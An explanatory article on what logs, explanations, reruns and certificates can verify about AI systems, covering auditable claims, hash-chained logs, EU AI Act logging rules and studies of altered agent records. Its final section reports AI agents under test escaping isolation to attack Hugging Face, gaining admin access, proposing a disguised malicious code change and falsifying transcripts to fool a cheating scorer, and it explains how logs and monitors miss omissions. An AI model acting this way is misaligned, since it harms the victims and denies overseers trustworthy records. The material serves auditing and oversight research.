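# What logging, explainability, reproducibility and certification can and cannot verify about AI systems

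## What it means to verify an AI system

To verify an AI system is to check a claim about it against evidence. Most such claims come from the companies that build or run the systems. For example, a bank might say that its credit model applies the same rule to every applicant, or a software firm might say that a person approves every email sent by its AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a mail client. Customers, regulators and courts can rarely check such claims directly. Engineers and lawmakers can offer them logs of what the system did, explanations of its outputs, attempts to reproduce its results, and certificates from outside bodies. The value of each depends on exactly what the company has claimed.

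### Claims, evidence and specifications

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, with evidence and arguments that can bear on how likely it is to be true. The paper borrows from safety engineers, who separate the claim from the evidence (test results, design documents, past experience) and from the argument that links the two. The argument is easy to forget, but even a million log entries don't support a claim until someone explains how they bear on it. Many claims are too vague to be verified. The paper's list of typical claims includes a developer's promise to act in a way that aligns with society's interests, and it is hard to think of a record that would refute that.

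Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, go further and require a claim to specify, before anyone looks at a record, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this standard, and neither does the more precise-sounding "A person approves every external email." Their rewritten version says that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm during March, that email complied with version 3 of a numbered policy. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and every month except March. Making a claim checkable usually requires narrowing it in this way, and a company may be tempted to advertise the broad claim while an auditor checks the narrow one.

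The policy in that example is a specification, a written statement of what a system must do. A specification can be wrong or incomplete, so engineers separate verification from validation. The glossary entry *verification* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses the wording of the quality standard ISO 9000, defines it as confirming by objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. The entry *validation* defines it as confirming that the product fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the people who wrote the requirements misunderstood what was needed.

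The terms are used inconsistently. The same glossary also includes a systems engineering organization's definition of validation as finding out whether a system satisfies specified requirements, which is nearly what ISO means by verification. A buyer who reads that a product "has been validated" should therefore ask what it was validated against. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing AI keeps the ISO distinction and adds that a supplier can verify a system against the client's specifications without knowing much about the client, whereas validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the user. The outline also says that some requirements are hard to make precise enough to verify, and that findings about AI systems will often be probabilities. NIST was taking comments on a draft evaluation framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), until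 6 October 2026.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches its owner's intention. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who warned in 1985 that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its owner intends. Such a proof about a model is a formal guarantee, but verification in the broad sense also includes much weaker evidence.

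### Four tools, four questions

An investigator reads a log to learn what happened. An explanation is meant to show why the system produced a given output. Someone who runs the system again, or rebuilds it from the same code and data, finds out whether they get the same result. A buyer learns from a certificate who has checked the system and against which requirements.

Brundage and colleagues covered all four in their 2020 report. They recommended audit trails, research on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), third-party auditing, and government funding for computing power so that academics could test industry's claims, including by reproducing systems. The proposals have since become more detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, sets out graded levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. None of the four establishes whether an output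 was right, but a reader who sees that a system has passed all four can easily assume that someone checked.

### The two-worlds test

One way to test whether evidence settles a claim is to ask whether exactly the same evidence could exist both if the claim were true and if it were false. If it could, the evidence does not settle the claim, however much of it there is.

Zhao and colleagues prove this as their Lemma 1. An auditor applies a rule to the records, and the rule returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim holds and "contradicted" only when the claim fails. A world is one complete history of the period, including the records, that fits their assumptions about who writes what. The lemma states that if a sound rule is given the same records in two worlds and the claim holds in only one, it must return "undecidable"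 in both.

The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule returns the same verdict in both. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

The hard part in practice is deciding which worlds are possible. Zhao and colleagues assume that a company under audit may leave actions out of its records but never invents one, and that independent parties record accurately whatever passes through them. Drop the second assumption and more worlds become possible, so fewer claims come out as supported. A verdict therefore rests on assumptions as well as on records, and an auditor ought to state both. (Under these assumptions a company's own log can never show that the company left nothing out of it.)

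The designers of a record can apply the same idea in advance. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) puts it as a formula. Let $\tau$ stand for one complete run of a system, $c(\tau)$ for whether the claim is true of that run, and $\phi_E(\tau)$ for what a chosen set of record fields $E$ preserves of it. The fields suffice for the claim exactly when, for every pair of runs,

$$\phi_E(\tau_1) = \phi_E(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2).$$

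If two runs would leave the same record but the claim is true of only one, the record is missing a field. Whether the record is sufficient depends on the record and the claim, not on how cautious the verifier is. A verifier who always abstains never makes a mistake, but that does not make an empty record sufficient.

This test is strict. Much useful evidence makes it unlikely that a claim is false without ruling that out, and Brundage and colleagues asked only for evidence that bears on likelihood. That weaker standard is often the realistic one, but some evidence fails even that. By Bayes's rule, the odds on a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

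### An invented example: the lender

Suppose a lender's automated system declines any applicant whose annual income is below 30,000. The application form has a box marked "income" that does not specify monthly or annual. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month, or 48,000 a year, writes 4,000. The system treats the figure as annual and declines her.

The lender now applies all four tools. The log accurately records the income of 4,000 that the system used, the threshold of 30,000 and the refusal. The explanation sent to the applicant, "income too low", is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output. The system would have approved her if the income field had contained a figure above 30,000. When an engineer reruns the application, the system refuses it again. An auditor has certified, correctly, that the lender follows its written procedure.

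The two-worlds test compares two cases in which the applicant is refused. In one, she earns 4,000 a year, as some students and part-time workers do, and the refusal is correct under the lender's rule. In the other, she earns 4,000 a month and the refusal is a mistake. The log, the explanation, the rerun and the certificate are the same in both. They support the claim that the system compared the income figure it held with the threshold and acted on the result. They do not show whether she earns less than 30,000 a year, and more of the same evidence would not help, because all of it depends on the same recorded figure.

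A payslip does help, because it comes from the employer and differs between the two worlds. A monthly slip would show about 333 in the first and 4,000 in the second. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on how far verification of AI reasoning can go, gives the general reason. The truth of a statement about the world depends on the world, so no check internal to a system can fully verify such statements, and the best available option is to check them against outside evidence. The lender must still trust the payslip, which might be forged or show one unusually good month. Yampolskiy describes the resulting regress, in which every verifier needs another verifier and the chain ends in practice with someone whom nobody has checked. The lender can stop at the payslip if it acknowledges that it has not verified the payslip itself.

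Whether the lender's mistake belongs to verification or to validation depends on how the specification is worded. If the specification is "decline applicants who earn less than 30,000 a year", the system violates it, and a good enough verification would find the fault. If it is "decline when the income field is below 30,000", the system meets it, and the fault is in the specification.

One modest remedy is to state the limits of the evidence in the record itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes records of changes in public registries in which each entry lists the claims it supports and the claims it does not. If the lender's log had noted that nobody had checked the income against an outside document, the applicant would have known what to send, though the note would not have corrected the refusal.

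### Why absence is harder to verify than presence

Claims that something is present are usually easier to verify than claims that it is absent. One example establishes that a system can do something or has done it, but establishing that it cannot or never did requires ruling out every case, including those nobody tried. "A person approved every external email" is a claim of absence because it means that no external email went out without a person's approval. Zhao and colleagues show that one email with no recorded approval contradicts the claim if the record of approvals is complete, while supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any such email.

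Programmers have known the limits of testing since at least 1972, when Edsger Dijkstra remarked that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which Dijkstra knew, that if a program accepts only a finite set of inputs, testers can try them all. This is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts that are only ten tokens long.

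Tests of dangerous abilities have the same difficulty. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the first published results on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, the model exploited 5% of a class of memory errors. Project Naptime's researchers then gave it better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The 5% was far below what the model could do, and nothing in the first test indicated this. GPT-4 Turbo has since been superseded, but a low score on such a test still doesn't establish the limit of a model's abilities.

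Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that more work on the model cannot fully close this gap, because part of it lies with the evaluator. Any evaluator sorts what it sees into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and must give all members of a group the same verdict. A model that draws all of its evaluator's distinctions and some finer ones can produce outputs that reflect only the evaluator's groups, so the evaluator cannot detect the finer distinctions. But if a model fails to distinguish two inputs that the evaluator separates, it gives the same answer to both when the test requires different ones, and an evaluator who tries both inputs will catch it. Passing a test therefore shows that a model can draw at least the distinctions the test requires, but doesn't rule out finer ones. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour cannot tell a weak model from a stronger one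 that imitates it exactly.

The result comes from a single-author preprint and concerns an idealised model that carries no memory between tests. It shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could find it. Mahran also warns that passing a test is limited evidence that a competence is present, because it proves only what the test can distinguish. For example, a system that merely copies its input back passes his basic test of discrimination without being competent at anything.

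Some claims that an AI system lacks a capability can be verified from its design. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the deliberately trivial example that GPT-2, an early text-only language model, cannot process audio. GPT-2's architecture and training data are enough to establish this without a test. But this holds only for the model on its own, since a system that connects GPT-2 to a transcription program can process audio.

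More often, people conclude that there are no problems because none were found. *Silent Success* (2026) analyses a software release gate, an automatic check that a product must pass before release. The gate counted violations only among the cases that had produced a result, and it passed the release because the count was zero. Some of the checks had never run. The gate worked as its rule specified, so verification against that rule would have found nothing wrong. *ClaimReceipt* requires its users to fix the list of expected records before they see any outcomes, and comparing the results with such a list would have revealed the missing checks.

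## What a log can and cannot prove

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. An investigator can examine what it contains far more easily than what it leaves out. The release gate in *Silent Success* had a similar weakness. It approved a product because it counted faults only among the checks that had run.

### What goes into a log

For a model that only answers questions, a useful log contains each input and output, the time, and the version of the model and its settings. An agent also acts, so its log needs more. The harness usually writes this log. It is the software that runs the agent and passes requests and results between the model and its tools. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the events that matter for checking whether a policy was followed: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals,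 and the handing of work from one agent to another.

A log can have an entry for every event and still lack the details an auditor needs. In one example from Nian and colleagues, the log records that an agent called a database but not the query or the result, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. In another, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent reworked it to get past the check. Nian and colleagues also prove that if no relevant entry contains a field on which a rule depends, nobody can determine from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds.

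Designers easily forget to include a field for the agent's authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each tool call raises the questions of whose authority the agent is using, for which task, through which chain of delegation and within what limits. A valid credential is not enough to answer them, because an agent can hold the password to a mailbox without having permission to send a particular message. To check that the agent in use is the one the company documented, Zhao and colleagues would want the log to identify the versions of the model, the tool descriptions, and controls such as the approval step.

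Current guidance doesn't always go this far. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record in a September 2026 draft on agent identity. Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that score credit applications, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty applies from December 2027 for uses like credit scoring and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) explains that the logs must help identify situations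 in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it is on the market, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor its operation. Article 13 requires providers to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs, and Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not prescribe a format or a list of fields, and Article 12 does not mention tamper-proofing.

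Two standards would supply the missing detail, but neither is final. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. Its draft, which the European standards committee CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sets out common logging capabilities and an information model for the events. The other is CEN's European standard, *prEN 18229-1*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. This connection matters legally because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

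ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026 and was still at that stage in September, according to Zhao and colleagues. prEN 18229-1 went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and was "under approval" at the end of September. CEN planned to publish it on 30 May 2027. It could be published sooner under an exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), that lets a draft skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and defers any comments to the next version. The first harmonised standard under the Act, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December, covers quality management, not logging.

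The European draft is more specific than Article 12 about what logs are for. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system operated like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The second is hard to verify from a log that the system writes about itself, because it means showing that the system never operated outside that purpose. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

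The draft also follows an information-security standard in defining integrity as both accuracy and completeness. Zhao and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. Cryptography can provide only this narrower kind of integrity, usually with a hash chain.

### A hash chain on three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Suppose an agent's log has three entries:

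- $e_1$: 10:02, read the client folder
- $e_2$: 10:04, emailed the contract to the buyer
- $e_3$: 10:09, closed the task

The harness computes a fingerprint for each entry, and from the second entry onwards it includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation:

$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3).$$

Say the results are 7c1e, b940 and 25fa (invented, and much shorter than real ones). Someone later changes "the buyer" in the second entry to "our lawyer". An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7c1e for the first entry but gets e3d8 for the second, which does not match the stored b940.

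The editor can try to cover this up by storing e3d8 instead. But the third fingerprint was computed from b940, so the third entry fails, and the editor has to replace its fingerprint with 61ac. The chain is then consistent again, and an auditor who has only the file will find nothing wrong.

The chain therefore needs an outside check. If another party kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 25fa, comparing it with the end of the rewritten chain exposes the edit. Such a copy is called a checkpoint, and a single one protects every entry before it. A digital signature can also expose an edit, provided the editor does not have the signing key. Nian and colleagues rank log protection, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In their tests, a component that checked each action beforehand and kept a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds,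 so delay is a weak reason to leave a log unprotected.

Suppose the agent emailed the contract and the harness never wrote the second entry. The chain then has two entries, both fingerprints are correct, and the outside party's checkpoint matches because it was taken from the shorter chain. Or suppose the harness wrote "our lawyer" at 10:04 although the email had gone to the buyer. The chain preserves that false entry just as it would a true one. A hash chain with an outside checkpoint shows that nobody altered the entries after the checkpoint, but not that the entries are true or that none is missing. Financial auditing standards have long treated occurrence, whether recorded events happened, separately from completeness, whether every event was recorded.

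### The email case

Zhao and colleagues work through an example that needs all of these distinctions. They constructed its records for teaching and ran no agent. In the example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The claim is the narrowed one from the previous section, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to be covered by a grant. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery to an outside address.

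At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the March claim is true.

Next the auditor gets all three records for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same attachment fingerprint. The agent's log contains a reference to the grant. This email complied with P-7, but to verify the claim, the auditor still needs the same match for every other email in March.

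Another email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, under the user's account, but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log has no grant that covers it. If that log is complete for the period, this one email is enough to contradict the claim. It doesn't show that the user objected to the email. The user may well have clicked "yes", but P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface is not one.

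In the fourth case, which looks similar, an email has no grant in any surviving record, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues instead have the auditor return "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

Finally, the auditor receives a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails. The gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, but since nobody knows who sent it, its status under P-7 is undecidable too. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could have determined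 that status.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

The press email is an instance of a general result, Proposition 1 in Zhao and colleagues, about policies that require a grant for every action of some kind. If the records show such an action, and a grant log that is complete for the period contains no grant covering it, then "contradicted" is the correct verdict in every world that fits the records. The action took place in every such world, because independent writers are accurate and the company invents nothing. A complete log would contain any grant that covered the action, so there was no grant and the claim is false.

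No similar method works for supporting a claim. The paper derives three corollaries from the two-worlds test, and each proof starts with a world in which the claim is true and constructs another, with the same records, in which it is false.

No sound rule can ever return "supported" if a violating action could always occur without changing the independent records. This is the case whenever the auditor reads only the company's own log, because the company can leave the action out.

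The second corollary applies when the policy requires a person to approve each action with its particular arguments. If the independent records do not show that approval for some action, they are consistent with nobody having approved it, so again no sound rule returns "supported". This holds even if the agent itself logged an approval.

The third applies the first to cryptography. Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the entries the company submits cannot justify "supported", because they all remain valid when an action was never logged.

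An independent record of the same events, kept by a party outside the audited system's control, can justify relying on an agent's log. The auditor compares the two records, looking for events missing from the agent's log and for entries in it that nothing else confirms. Financial auditors do the same when they trace a supplier's confirmation into a company's books. The second record is necessary but not sufficient, however. A gateway log covers only what passes through the gateway, and if the agent can reach the internet some other way, neither record will contain what it did there.

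These results assume that the company may omit actions from its log but never invents them. Relaxing this assumption would not help a company that relies on its own log, but it would weaken some refutations. For example, the gateway proves that the press email went out, but only the agent's own log entry shows that the agent sent it, rather than a person using the same account. The assumption is reasonable in this case because a company has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, but it is less reasonable for entries that make the company look good.

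Independence also comes in degrees. In the email case, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. This separation protects against a faulty agent or a careless agent team, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it.

### Testing real agent records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real logs are wrong and whether a careful reader would notice, which the constructed email case and the mathematical corollaries cannot show. It first examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen kept nothing comparable. A language model made these judgments from the source code, citing file and line, and a model from another company agreed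 on fifteen of the sixteen. No human checked the judgments on this property, and on the other properties people agreed with the model slightly less often than the researchers had required in advance. The finding is plausible but deserves a human audit.

They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out some of the model's output, and in another 14 it added output the model had not produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected from the three-entry example, because the records were already false when the chain was computed.

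Some records were also misleading even though nobody had tampered with them or meant to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection, and nothing in the saved record suggests a gap. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

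To find out what readers notice, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. They took 115 records from these runs and made a copy of each with one careful change that removed, reworded or added something. A strong model that saw the original and the copy side by side could not pick out the altered one better than chance. Three language models then read the records one at a time and judged whether each was altered. Twenty people did the same, with each record judged by a majority vote of three people.

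| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 3.7 |

The last column divides the first rate by the second to show how much a flag multiplies the odds that a record is altered. Gemini caught the most alterations, but it raised so many false alarms that its flags were the least informative. Claude's flags were the most informative, but even they would be weak evidence where tampering is rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in eleven of Claude's flags would be correct.

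Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with an omission unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, rejecting 8 of 14 records with an omission and 11 of 14 honest ones. A better model might improve on the rewritten records, where a careful reader can sometimes spot an inconsistency. But no model can detect an omission from the record alone if an honest run could have produced the same record.

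Logs are still useful. With the record, the three models correctly named the programming fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But when each model labelled the passages it had relied on as either the agent's own words or corroboration, all three overstated the share that was corroboration, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Even a confident, correct account of a run can rest mostly on what the agent wrote about itself.

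### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues then used a separate process to keep a second record, a ledger, outside the harness. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. One check looks for ledger items missing from the harness's record, and the other looks for items in that record missing from the ledger.

The cleanest test used 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5, with all the comparison rules fixed beforehand. The two checks found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed material flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly identifying tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

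The checks did less well in an earlier test on runs with another model. They found 109 of 115 altered records, but they also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when using only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. One harmless condition caused most of these false alarms, and after the researchers extended the list of exceptions, the checks still flagged one clean record. Anyone who adopts the method should expect to adjust it for each new log format and to get false alarms in the meantime.

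The researchers also tested their method by giving a model the rules and having it try to slip false additions past the checks. Of its 100 attempts, 35 got past the original check, all through the same gap. A stricter version, fixed with one line of code after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. In another test, the harness gave the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its record. The message log matched the record because it had accurately copied the false message. The log of programs exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred because it had separately recorded that the test failed. A second log therefore has to record the event in question where it happens, since a log of the messages the agent received can't verify what the computer did.

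The ledger is only as trustworthy as its operator. The researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy was identical. In a dispute, such copies could expose an operator who had rewritten the ledger, at least where it records messages. The study covers five harnesses, one operator and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it provides little evidence about agents that work for days across many services. It does show that the comparison works on real records, which the mathematics could not establish.

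### Is a tamper-evident log enough?

The Help Net Security article argues for signing each of an agent's actions with a key the agent does not hold, chaining the signatures, and storing the receipts where the agent cannot reach them. Its author, who is building a tool that does this, writes that a log someone could alter without detection has no value as evidence, and that any implementation that follows these principles will satisfy the aim of Article 12.

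Sealing a log with a chain and an outside checkpoint makes selective dishonesty much harder. A company with an unsealed log can wait for a complaint and then edit the entry that matters. Once the log is sealed, anyone who wants to hide an action must leave it out at the time, before knowing which of thousands of actions will cause trouble. A sealed log is therefore better evidence than an unsealed one, though it cannot prove that an action missing from it never happened.

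But unprotected logs can prove more than this argument implies, and protected logs less. An unprotected log can still be damaging evidence against the company that kept it, since few companies forge records of their own violations. And protecting a log does not add the actions that an agent's harness failed to record, as SWE-agent's routinely did with some actions. If the agent's software decides which actions to submit for signing, the receipts cover only those actions. If every action has to pass through the signing component to take effect, that component can keep a second record, which can reveal actions missing from the agent's own log. Buyers who hear "tamper-proof logs" should ask whether anything other than the agent's own software records its actions.

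### The privacy cost of fuller logs

A second writer doubles the number of places where personal information can leak. The ledger in *Hearsay* held every message to and from the model, and for an agent that handles medical or legal files, it would include much of their contents. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect, keep and redact evidence. This is right, but it leaves open how much evidence to give up for privacy.

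Fixing the claim first helps, because it shows which fields the auditor needs. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only those, with limits on access and retention. In their email case the gateway stores a fingerprint of each attachment and not the attachment itself, which is enough to check that the document sent was the document approved. (Fingerprints are not perfectly private. Anyone who already has a copy of a document can compute its fingerprint and find out whether the agent sent it.)

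Removing an entry from a hash chain to protect someone's privacy breaks the chain just as a dishonest deletion would. A designer can avoid this by chaining only fingerprints and storing the content separately, so that deleting the content leaves a visible gap and an intact chain. Any claim that depended on the content can then be neither proved nor disproved. That loss may be acceptable for a log of emails after a year or so. The case for keeping the content, and for restricting who can read it, is much stronger for a system that could cause irreversible harm. The European draft would have providers of such systems keep logs until the harm comes to light.

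### What should have happened

Even a complete and accurate log does not contain the standard for judging the events it records. The email complied with P-7 because P-7 allows any email within an approved grant. Under a policy that banned sending contracts by email, the same three records would show a violation. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft leaves the choice of policy to each organisation, so an auditor has to separately obtain the version of the policy that was in force at the time.

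Some policies cannot be checked against log fields. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information". To check compliance, someone must read the messages and judge what they reveal. CEN's draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, but a system can record such an event only if its designers have specified what to expect.

The lender's log in the previous section was complete and accurate, but no field showed that the threshold was annual and the applicant's figure was monthly.

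## What investigators have learned from logs after failures

A log can help people reconstruct a failure afterwards, detect it while there is still time to act, or prevent it. It can help prevent a failure only if a person or program reads it and has the power to intervene. How much a log helps in a given case depends on what the system recorded, who held the record, who read it and when, and which questions it left unanswered.

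### Two companies with half the story each

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its platform. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company used a language model to sort its security signals, and the pattern in those signals exposed the intrusion. It then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had a timeline within hours, but it still did not know which model had carried out the attack. Schneier (2026) quotes a later timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s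 Attack on Hugging Face*. To build it, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the attacking agents had left on an outside machine and matched them to its own platform's logs. It concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Ruling out access to anything else depends on how completely the platform's logs covered access to customer data.

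On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, when it asked Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder did but not who ran it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they described the intrusion in the news. The two companies identified the source by comparing records, which is the practical reason for having a second party keep its own logs.

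### Counting the agents

The fullest public reconstruction is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and from a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised on a shared server. The copy held 1.2 million entries, which the investigators reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

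These figures depend on which records OpenAI provided. It chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the board.

METR then checked the larger set of transcripts for completeness. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, because most were missing small parts. This test is good at finding accidental gaps, but it would not expose an agent that took part without posting. It also gives less protection against a company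 that withheld matching parts of the board and the transcripts, since both came from OpenAI. METR found no sign that OpenAI had done so.

The transcripts also did not include the time of each action. METR had to estimate the times, and it checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times.

No person could have read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents left a lot of data out of an early figure and invented differences between two datasets. One of the attacking agents proposed a malicious code change under an innocuous label, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly say that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have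 caught them. Hugging Face analyzed its own log with an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, but only because commercial models' safeguards had blocked its requests.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

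### Altered and missing records

The agents falsified some of the transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked out how to make a transcript differ from what had happened. In one test, a transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" after a command that should have printed "REAL". METR found clear evidence of such alterations in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. All were small and obvious experiments. METR looked for subtler alterations and found none, but it concedes that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

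OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. The apparent conflict is worth resolving because OpenAI now plans to rely more heavily on automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

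Anyone on the message board could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which agent held it. METR could often identify the author anyway by tracing a message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

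By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the servers that hosted the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. METR also did not see messages from an earlier board, which agents used before OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July. It had to rely on OpenAI's statement that nothing critical to the incident was missing from that period.

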